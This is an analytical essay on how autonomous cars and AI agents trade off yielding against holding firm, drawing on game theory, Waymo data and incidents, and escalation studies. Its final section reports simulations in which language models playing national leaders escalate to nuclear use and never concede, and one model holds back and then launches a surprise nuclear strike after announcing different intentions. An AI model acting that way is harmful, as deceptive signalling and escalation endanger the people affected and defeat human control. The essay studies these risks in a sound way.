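A robot freezes if it plans for everything other people might do, but if it assumes they will behave well, it has no protection when they don't. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a middle course called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The designer defines the worst behaviour that can reasonably be expected of other drivers and guarantees safety against it.

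The three authors, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, start from the fact that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They build the model from five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
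2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The third rule matters most at the junction. A car with priority still shouldn't drive into one that fails to yield.

The model turns such rules into formulas. For the first, it gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

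d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a while it does so. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. (If d comes out negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 54 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

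- During the response time, the rear car travels 7.5 metres, plus 0.25 because it is accelerating.
- It then brakes from 16 metres per second, which takes 16² / 8 = 32 metres.
- The front car stops in 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres.

The safe gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time, at a rate of at least b. It must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The rear car can follow this rule without knowing what the driver in front intends. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following it will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

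It does need a value for B, which it can't observe. The other numbers in the example stay the same in this table:

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car (m/s²) | Safe gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 28.5 |
| No limit | 39.8 |

If the designer assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 2.8 metres too short in the worst case. Assuming no limit means treating every car ahead as already stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set these limits, because the limits determine what every driver may assume about the others.

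In effect, the model applies maximin to a limited list of behaviours, and somebody still has to judge which ones are too unlikely to include. Its advantage is that this judgement becomes a number that engineers and regulators can see and argue about.

The guarantee covers crashes but not delays. Its creators wanted to avoid overly defensive driving that blocks traffic, but a car that never moved would also never hit anyone from behind. The designer has to limit the disruption caused by stopping in some other way.

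Researchers have since developed the model further. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to it, cites a software library, a calibration against recorded human driving, and extensions for swerving and uncertain perception. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. That result covers one car following another, but not two cars meeting at a junction.

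The UN draft seems to give regulators less of a role in setting the numbers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the draft relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on monitoring and the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer could use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in its safety case but would presumably have to defend its own value for B.

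### A checklist for judging a fallback

These questions apply to any agent that has a fallback, including one that negotiates or trades.

1. What triggers the fallback, and how often will that happen on an ordinary day and on the worst day of the year?
2. Where does the agent end up, and who pays for its being there? For a car, the answer should include the people behind it and the emergency services.
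3. Can the agent get there if the part that failed is one it needs for the journey?
4. How long can it stay there before a battery runs down, an offer expires or a passenger needs to get out?
5. What ends the fallback? If a person has to respond, what does the agent do when nobody responds?
6. What happens if every copy of the agent does the same thing at once, in the same place?
7. Would a reduced mode, such as a lower speed or a smaller spending limit, do less harm than a full stop?
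8. What does the fallback assume about other people's behaviour, who chose those assumptions, and what happens if they are wrong?
9. Does the operator record long waits, or only crashes and retrievals?

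## Checking whether others can take advantage of yielding

A car that brakes for almost every stranger gives people a reason to push in front of it. How strong that reason is depends on what they gain when the car brakes and what they lose when it doesn't. A designer can estimate both before release to check whether people are likely to exploit a yielding default.

### What pushing is worth to the counterpart

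Suppose a pedestrian can wait for a car or step out in front of it. Compared with waiting, stepping out gains G if the car yields and loses L if the car holds firm. If the car holds firm with probability q, the average gain from stepping out is:

(1 − q)G − qL

This is negative, so pushing stops paying, when:

q > G / (G + L)

This is the same break-even calculation from the counterpart's side, so G is its T − R and L is its S − P. If G is 5 seconds and L is 100 seconds, the threshold is 5/105, or just under 5%.

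The next table keeps G at 5 seconds and varies L. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the average harm the car has to threaten per push.

| Counterpart's loss if the car holds firm (L) | How often the car must hold firm | Average harm per push (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 83% | 0.8 |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 2.5 |
| 100 seconds | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 seconds | 0.5% | 5.0 |
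| A year of life | 1 time in 6.3 million | 5.0 |

The low percentages mean that a car can yield nearly always and still discourage pushing, but they are low only because L is so bad. When L is an injury, holding firm means driving at somebody who is already in the road.

The threat also works only on people who know about it and respond to it. Small children, drunk people and people who misjudge the car's speed will step out anyway. If 100 of them do, a car that keeps going 5% of the time will hit about five. Once somebody has stepped out, the car does better by braking, so the threat is credible only if the designer commits the car in advance to hitting people it could have avoided, which few human drivers plan to do.

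Negotiating agents can use the same condition with much less at stake, since the worst result is a lost sale. In the earlier sale, G is $3 and L is $2, so an agent has to hold firm more than 60% of the time to stop counterparts from pushing. That is a high threshold for language models that concede too readily.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk model

The best-known prediction about exploiting driverless cars comes from *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), which summarises a model of a pedestrian and a driver playing chicken at a crosswalk. Millard-Ball wrote that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be inattentive or drunk. In the terms used above, human error keeps q above the threshold even though hardly any driver wants to hit anyone.

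A driverless car doesn't drink or look at a phone, and it follows the law. If it has enough room to brake, q is close to zero and pedestrians can cross whenever they like. Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050, with children playing basketball in residential streets and cyclists riding in the middle of the lane. He also expected driverless cars to cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. *Pedestrians walk freely in a world of self-driving cars*, a 2016 university press release, quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to being on a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

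Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three ways he considered this might turn out. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping people at the edge. Governments might respond with fences and fines for jaywalking. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still get pedestrians to give way at a crosswalk, which a driverless car can't do.

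San Francisco isn't a fair test of the model, which concerns streets where most cars drive themselves. Driverless taxis have carried passengers there for years without pedestrians taking over the streets, but someone who steps into the road there today may well be stepping in front of a human driver.

The cars also yield less reliably than in the model. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in one week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* quotes Fowler as saying that he could make a car stop by darting into the street. Pedestrians can still exploit cars that behave like this, but in a worse way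 than Millard-Ball described, because those who dart out get to cross sooner than those who wait politely.

People also don't start pushing ahead of a car just because they see an empty driver's seat. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and watched 67 people meet the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians who reported seeing no driver still managed the encounter. However, they had no experience with driverless cars that they could exploit, so the study can't show how people who live around a robotaxi fleet will behave.

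### How often people exploit driverless cars

There are many anecdotes about people taking advantage of yielding. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes", so other cars dare to cut in front of it. But a designer needs to know how often this happens, and how that compares with the way people treat human drivers.

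The best data come from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. In 25,906 nine-second recordings that Waymo published, they found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 cases of a human driver cutting in front of another human-driven vehicle.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
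|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers left Waymos about 2 metres less room. The difference was nearly as large when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only encounters at similar speeds (7.51 metres for Waymos against 9.25).

They offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will brake, or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that a smaller gap is safe in front of a car that brakes smoothly. Only the first is a deliberate attempt to take advantage, but the Waymo has to deal with shorter gaps either way.

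Another possible explanation is that Waymos leave more space ahead of them, which may create room for manoeuvres that would be impossible elsewhere. The median driver cutting in was also going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven vehicle. Alhuraish and colleagues think this shows that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. But a car that is pulling away needs less of a gap, so the extra speed could explain some of the difference without any exploitation. Cut-ins with gaps under 5 metres were also rarer in front of Waymos, which fits badly with simple exploitation.

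People cut in front of human drivers too. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) cites a finding that up to 20.6% of cut-ins in Shanghai leave less than 1.5 seconds before a potential collision. Frequent cut-ins in front of a driverless car may therefore reflect how people drive in that city rather than drivers taking advantage of the car's yielding.

None of these figures is a rate per trip or per mile. There seems to be no public count of how often people block, delay or attack driverless cars, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the problem is growing. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. If people had attacked the car on one ride in 100,000, there would have been 150 attacks. That would be enough to keep the attacks in the news all year, even though the risk to any one passenger was very small.

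### Sequential Chicken

If every pedestrian did push, a car that always yields would never get anywhere, which is the freezing robot problem at its most extreme. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews Sequential Chicken, a model that Camara and Fox developed with colleagues to solve this problem. The model replaces the single choice between yielding and holding firm with a series of choices as the two sides approach each other.

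In the model, a car y squares away and a pedestrian x squares away are approaching the same point at right angles. On each turn, each chooses at the same time whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). A crash occurs if both are within one square of the point at once. Both benefit from saving time, but a crash is much worse for each of them than slowing down.

Write v(y, x) for what each side can expect from a given position if both play their best. It depends on the four positions that could come next:

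| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

This is an ordinary two-by-two game once we know the four values. We find them by starting at the end, where the two have either crashed or passed, and working backwards one turn at a time.

In the last position where they can still avoid a crash, both are three squares away. If both go fast, they crash. If both go slow, they end up two squares away and crash on the next turn, because "slow" only means half speed. They miss each other only if one goes slow and the other fast. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds and slowing for a turn as a loss of half a second. As with the two identical cars at the junction, nothing determines which of them should slow down. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each goes slow with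 a probability of 49.9%, and they crash about half the time.

That position is therefore worth about −50 seconds to each side, and this number goes into the tables for earlier positions. When they are further away, each side is less likely to slow down on any given turn, since the other may still do so later. The probability rises towards a half as they get closer. Once one side slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first.

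Both sides have to mix between slowing and going fast, because if either side's choice were certain, the other would exploit it or crash into it. If the car always slowed, for example, the pedestrian would always go fast. By the time they are close, one of them has almost certainly slowed, so crashes are rare, but the chance of one never reaches zero. Even a small chance influences the pedestrian because, as in the G/(G + L) condition, a crash is much worse than a short wait.

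A crash harms a pedestrian more than a car. When Camara and Fox account for this difference, the weaker side yields more often. They note that this could make it rational to buy a heavier car, at least until everyone else buys one too.

Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to hit people deliberately, even occasionally, and warn that a court might treat a death resulting from that programming decision as premeditated. They suggest replacing the threat of a crash with something milder, such as coming uncomfortably close.

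### An experiment with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model at the University of Lincoln with a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person. The vehicle used Sequential Chicken to choose between full and half speed, counting a crash as a loss of 100 seconds for each side. It could move only while a safety operator on board held a switch.

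Each of 27 volunteers crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. The researchers recorded 5,773 moments, of which 572 were contested, meaning that the two would have collided at their current speeds. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle in 43%. Pedestrians almost never slowed when they were 4 metres from the crossing point, and nearly all had yielded by the time they reached it. The model predicted this pattern closely except in the last metre, where it predicted yielding about half the time and almost all pedestrians yielded.

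The pedestrians' 57% success rate partly reflects the experiment's design. After each crossing, the operator moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost, to produce as many close contests as possible. This pushes the result towards an even split. Every crossing also used the same controller, so the experiment doesn't show that the vehicle made better progress than one that always yields.

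The model fitted best when pedestrians treated a crash as no worse than losing 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. The volunteers had little reason to worry, because the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, much slower than a stroll, and they knew the operator would intervene. To match the vehicle's speed, they had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking pace. They may also have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than a collision. Camara and Fox had found the same 3-second value in an earlier laboratory study of people walking towards each other. In virtual reality, where a car could appear to hit them, people behaved as if a crash were as bad as losing an almost unlimited amount of time.

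The difference affects the choice of q. If pedestrians gain 5 seconds by pushing and act as though L is 100 seconds, the vehicle needs to hold firm about 5% of the time. If they feel safe and act as though L is 3 seconds, it needs to hold firm 62.5% of the time.

The operator made three emergency stops by letting go of the switch. Each time, the pedestrian later admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said they would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three cases are only anecdotal evidence, but in each one the pedestrian took advantage of the operator, the one part of the system certain to yield.

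### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars were known for giving way. In a radio interview, KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that if you tied with a Waymo at a four-way stop, it would always let you go. By late 2025 this had changed. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

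Some passengers like the change. One told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown, where they used to get stuck. Others complained of abrupt lane changes, missing turn signals and a car that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its bumper. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket, because California law at the time gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, and that they have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

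Federal regulators have been investigating cases where Waymos failed to yield. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing, as CBS News reported. Waymo recalled its software that December. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

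NHTSA is also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the child stepped out from behind an SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Waymo says that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

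Safety experts told The Verge (2026) that such incidents were concerning given the company's aim of more assertive driving. That aim could plausibly have contributed to the school bus violations, but nobody has shown that it did, and a car can also pass a bus because its software misreads the scene. The Santa Monica car was braking, so that crash is weak evidence about refusing to yield.

The same agency's administrator also complained to driverless-car developers on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). One general level of assertiveness can't fix both problems, because a car should be firmer with a driver at a four-way stop without also being firmer with a school bus.

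### Passengers in stopped cars

Some people stop a driverless car to keep it there. On 9 May 2026, two men attacked a Waymo at a stoplight in San Francisco with a passenger, Sherman Watson, inside. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that one man grabbed the bumper and the car stayed where it was. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it while Waymo's remote staff declined Watson's request to move it. Watson said he feared the men would kill him. The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to Barmann.

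In January, a man spent about six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo carrying another passenger, Doug Fulop, and threatened to kill everyone inside. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that Waymo refused to direct the car away while someone was standing near it. The company called the attack a "rare occurrence". The story notes that a taxi driver would have driven off.

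The G/(G + L) condition is little help here because it assumes that the counterpart wants to get past, and an attacker isn't trying to save five seconds. S, the harm that yielding does to the passenger, may be ten minutes of terror and a possible injury instead of a short delay, so a designer who has estimated it from ordinary traffic will have it badly wrong.

Driving off still isn't obviously right. A car that moves when someone is holding its bumper could drag them under the wheels, and software that drives off when it detects an attack might mistake a fallen pedestrian for an attacker. Some passengers also prefer a car that stays put. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles, told the newspaper that he felt safe behind locked doors and that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. The men left after about five minutes. Backing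 away slowly when the space behind is clear would be a reasonable compromise, but it fails if attackers stand both in front of and behind the car.

### Other ways to discourage pushing

Based on the table at the start of this section, one option is to replace a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A car could edge forward, sound its horn, or come uncomfortably close to a pedestrian. Camara and Fox use the anthropologist Edward Hall's estimate that people feel others are in their personal space when they come within about 1.2 metres. If that discomfort is as bad as losing five seconds, the car has to cause it at least half the time to cancel a five-second gain. Something like this may already be happening. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that the engineering professor William Riggs saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had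 finished crossing.

Edging forward is much better than threatening a crash, but it puts the car closer to people, so a braking fault or a stumble can cause an injury. It also bothers people who are crossing legally but slowly, such as someone with a walking frame. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is legal. A sensible limit would be to edge forward only at a speed that lets the car stop if the person falls, and never toward someone who has priority.

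The car could also yield every time, with legal penalties imposed later using footage from the cameras it already carries. This would deter pedestrians from exploiting the car without making anyone face a moving vehicle. If a pedestrian's time is worth $20 an hour, saving five seconds by forcing the car to yield is worth about 3 cents. A $100 fine would cancel that gain on average if it followed one in every 3,600 such incidents.

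Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a newsletter essay, argues that Western cities will never fine pedestrians for ordinary jaywalking, because doing so would require face recognition on a huge scale, several American states and cities have recently decriminalised jaywalking, and robotaxi companies don't want to provoke the public. These objections are strong for jaywalking but much weaker for violence. Police have already charged people with attacking Waymos, including one San Francisco man accused of four incidents. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes another arrest in July, after a bystander filmed the attack.

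Watson's case shows how this deterrent can fail. Waymo refused to give him the footage, and the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges, according to Barmann. The passenger has a stronger reason to use the footage than the company that owns it. An operator that relies on later penalties should at least commit to handing over recordings when someone attacks a car with a passenger inside.

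A company could also make its cars hard to tell from human-driven ones, so that pedestrians would have to respond to the average car. Suppose human drivers hold firm 10% of the time and driverless cars never do. With a threshold of 4.8%, pushing would not be worthwhile until driverless cars made up just over half the traffic. This protection comes entirely from the danger that human drivers pose, so it fades as driverless cars replace them. Police and firefighters also need to recognise driverless cars quickly, and today's rooftop sensors make most of them easy to identify. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the cars could instead vary their behaviour slightly, which would make them harder to exploit without giving up collision avoidance.

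Finally, a city might prefer cars that yield. If a pedestrian saves five seconds and a passenger loses five, no time is lost overall, and many people would say the pedestrian deserved those seconds. Millard-Ball thought driverless cars could encourage planners to build streets around people on foot. In that case, a designer who makes the cars yield less often would take something valuable from the public to save passengers a little time.

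The argument is strong for a single crossing on a quiet street but weaker on a main road, where each pedestrian may also delay a bus full of people. Changing Lanes warns that ambulances and deliveries would slow down too, and suggests making it shameful to block a robotaxi. That would cost little, but shame probably won't stop the people who smash windows. Cities could instead let driverless cars yield freely on slow local streets and give them protected routes elsewhere, although new barriers and lanes take years to build. If driverless cars become much slower than ordinary ones, some passengers will go back to driving themselves, and pedestrians will again face distracted and drunk drivers.

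## Checking whether holding firm leads to escalation

Holding firm takes away the reward for pushing, but the counterpart may respond by holding firm too. Escalation is a sequence in which each side answers firmness with more firmness and the harm to both grows. It can happen even when neither side wants a fight, because one side may misread the other, retaliate slightly too hard, or commit itself before it can see that the other has done the same. Two machines can also go through the whole sequence before a person notices it has started.

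### Responses that overshoot

Suppose two agents in a dispute each try to match the harm the other last did to them. If both judge that harm accurately, the dispute stays the same size. But if each perceives the other's moves as 10% harsher than they were, each replies with 10% more harm than it received. One reply from each side then multiplies the harm by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, so after ten such exchanges it is 6.7 times as large.

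A designer can check for escalation by multiplying the two response factors. The dispute grows if the product is more than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. Two agents that each return 90% of what they receive will shrink a dispute to 12% of its original size in ten exchanges. But the designer controls only one of the factors. If the counterpart returns 120%, the agent has to return less than 83% for the dispute to die out.

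In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon got into a loop of this kind with their prices. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed it when a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. His blog post is now in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each.

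Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of another, bordeebook, which then set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

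Prices escalated without either seller trying to outlast the other. Profnath's rule kept its copy slightly cheaper than bordeebook's, which makes sense for a seller who wants to sell a book. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Either rule would have been harmless opposite a seller with a fixed price, but together they pushed prices up without limit because neither had a maximum. A smaller markup by bordeebook would have had the same effect more slowly, as long as it was above 0.17%. If profnath's rule had included a maximum of $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12.

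### Exchanges too fast for people

From $134.97, the same two rules would take about 51 exchanges to bring the price back to its peak. That would be more than seven weeks at one exchange a day, which gives the sellers plenty of time to check their prices, but only about five seconds at ten exchanges a second. Trading algorithms that react to one another at such speeds have contributed to market crashes.

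Military planners worry about the same problem with weapons. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), from a Washington think tank, warns that competition could push armed forces to hand control to machines even if they would rather not. A minor accident could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone could intervene. Some autonomous vehicles also keep operating when they lose contact with their controllers, so leaders who want to stop fighting may be unable to recall them. The same can happen with human troops. The British and Americans fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly.

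*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The report also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. If so, a machine would miss moves that might end an exchange while still reacting to those that extend it. But this was a single game in an exploratory study, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often.

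### Throwing away the steering wheel

A designer might hope to avoid escalation by making the agent's firmness so obvious that nobody challenges it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its own options. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly loses the ability to swerve should win.

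The best-known illustration of holding firm comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who imagined a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The tactic works only if the other driver sees this, understands what it means and can still swerve. Kahn pointed out that the first driver has a problem if the opponent isn't watching or does the same.

Suppose both companies in the sale from the earlier calculations can lock their agents into demanding $8, but each must decide before seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are the same as before ($5 each if neither locks its agent, $8 for the company that does and $2 for the other if only one does, and nothing if both do), so committing only moves the same game earlier.

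In the equilibrium where both companies use the same strategy, each locks its agent 60% of the time. Both do so in 36% of cases, and those sales fail. Each company earns $3.20 on average, less than the $5 it would earn if both left their agents free to compromise.

A company that can commit first, and show that it has, gets $8, so both companies have a reason to commit earlier and earlier. This produces a commitment race. The earlier a company commits, the less it knows about the counterparts its agent will meet, including whether they have already committed. The stakes are much higher at the junction, where a designer who can't see the other car's programming should lock in "always go" only if fewer than about 3 counterparts in 1,000 have done the same.

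Software is a good way to commit to a rule, since the rule stays fixed until the next update, but a counterpart has trouble verifying the commitment. A company that announces its cars never brake could be bluffing. Military writers disagree about how well automated threats work. CNAS thinks nobody would believe a country that claimed to have built a system that would start a war automatically and that no leader could stop. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have been more credible because they reduced human control. Players in RAND's wargame seem to have favoured the second view, since they changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve.

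### The war of attrition

In many standoffs, holding firm wastes time but doesn't lead to a crash. For example, two robotaxis facing each other on a narrow street just wait until one of them backs up. Game theorists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in the 1970s to study fights between animals.

Suppose two agents want a prize worth 100 to each of them, and each loses 1 for every minute the standoff lasts. When one quits, the other takes the prize. Neither knows how long the other will stay.

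The two agents can't both have a fixed quitting time in equilibrium. If one were certain to leave after 30 minutes, the other would stay for 31, and the first would then do better to leave immediately. Each therefore has to quit at an unpredictable time. An agent loses 1 by staying another minute and wins 100 if its counterpart quits during that minute. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected gain equals the loss, so staying and quitting are equally good. In the equilibrium where both agents behave the same way, each therefore quits at a rate of 1% a minute.

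The rest follows from that rate:

- The standoff ends as soon as either agent quits, which happens at a rate of 2% a minute, so it lasts 50 minutes on average.
- Each agent therefore spends 50 on average.
- Each wins the prize half the time, which is worth 50 on average.
- The expected gain is zero.

Together the agents spend an average of 100 to win a prize of 100. About one standoff in seven lasts longer than 100 minutes, and then even the winner has spent more than the prize is worth. This can happen without either agent making a mistake. After an hour, staying another minute still costs an agent 1 and still gives it a 1% chance of winning, so the time already lost gives neither a reason to leave.

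Bystanders can lose much more. Suppose the people stuck behind the two agents together lose 18 every minute. If the agents ignore this, those people lose 900 on average during the standoff. If each agent counts half of the bystanders' loss as its own, it treats each minute as a loss of 10 instead of 1, and the quitting rate rises to 10%. On average, the standoff then lasts 5 minutes and the bystanders lose 90.

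The game also has lopsided equilibria, in which one agent leaves at once because it expects the other to stay for as long as necessary. Neither agent loses anything by waiting, and the one that stays gets the full 100, but both need to know in advance which of them should leave.

### Deterrence and the spiral

The effect of holding firm depends on what the other side wants. In the war of attrition, each side knows this, but an agent often doesn't. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared two views of this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

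In the deterrence model, the counterpart is ambitious and is testing for weakness. If the agent concedes, the counterpart demands more and takes the agent's next threat less seriously, whereas firmness makes it stop. The usual example is Britain and France's concessions to Hitler in the 1930s.

In the spiral model, the counterpart mainly wants to be safe, but it can't verify the agent's intentions either, so it takes the agent's firmness for preparation to attack and prepares to defend itself. The agent then treats these preparations as proof of hostility. People often explain the outbreak of the First World War this way. Jervis observed that a side with defensive aims tends to assume everyone else knows they are defensive, so it sees no innocent reason for the other side's alarm.

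The two models give opposite advice. In this table, the numbers are what each outcome is worth to the agent.

| | Counterpart is testing for weakness | Counterpart is afraid |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds firm** | It backs off: 0 | It escalates: −60 |
| **Agent concedes** | It demands more: −40 | It calms down: 0 |

With these numbers, the agent should hold firm if the probability that the counterpart is testing it is above 60 / (60 + 40), or 0.6.

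Estimating that probability is hard because the two kinds of counterpart behave alike. Both say they only want a fair deal. A seller who raises the price after a refusal may be greedy or may be afraid of being cheated. Even the response to firmness is weak evidence, since an ambitious counterpart that suspects a bluff will escalate as well. Suppose half of ambitious counterparts and 60% of frightened ones answer firmness by escalating. An agent that starts out 60% sure it is being tested should be 56% sure after seeing one escalation. That change is enough to reverse its decision but gives it little reason for confidence. The agent also has to hold firm to get this evidence, and holding firm harms both sides if the counterpart is afraid.

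### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in this position by having language models play national leaders. The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported that all five models it tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by entering arms races and in rare cases by using nuclear weapons.

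Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a more detailed experiment in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

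At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

How far a crisis escalated depended heavily on who was playing. Payne compares three games that used the same scenario, in which a country that backed down might lose its allies.

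| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Tactical nuclear use | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |

GPT-5.2's restraint prevented a spiral when it played itself, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. Against the other models, it lost all four games that had no deadline. Its opponents learned that they could push it safely, as the deterrence model predicts.

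GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted a conventional move, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out. That track record came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time left, although a track record is usually some of the best evidence about a counterpart.

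Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side responsible knew when this happened. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent had no way to tell it from a deliberate attack.

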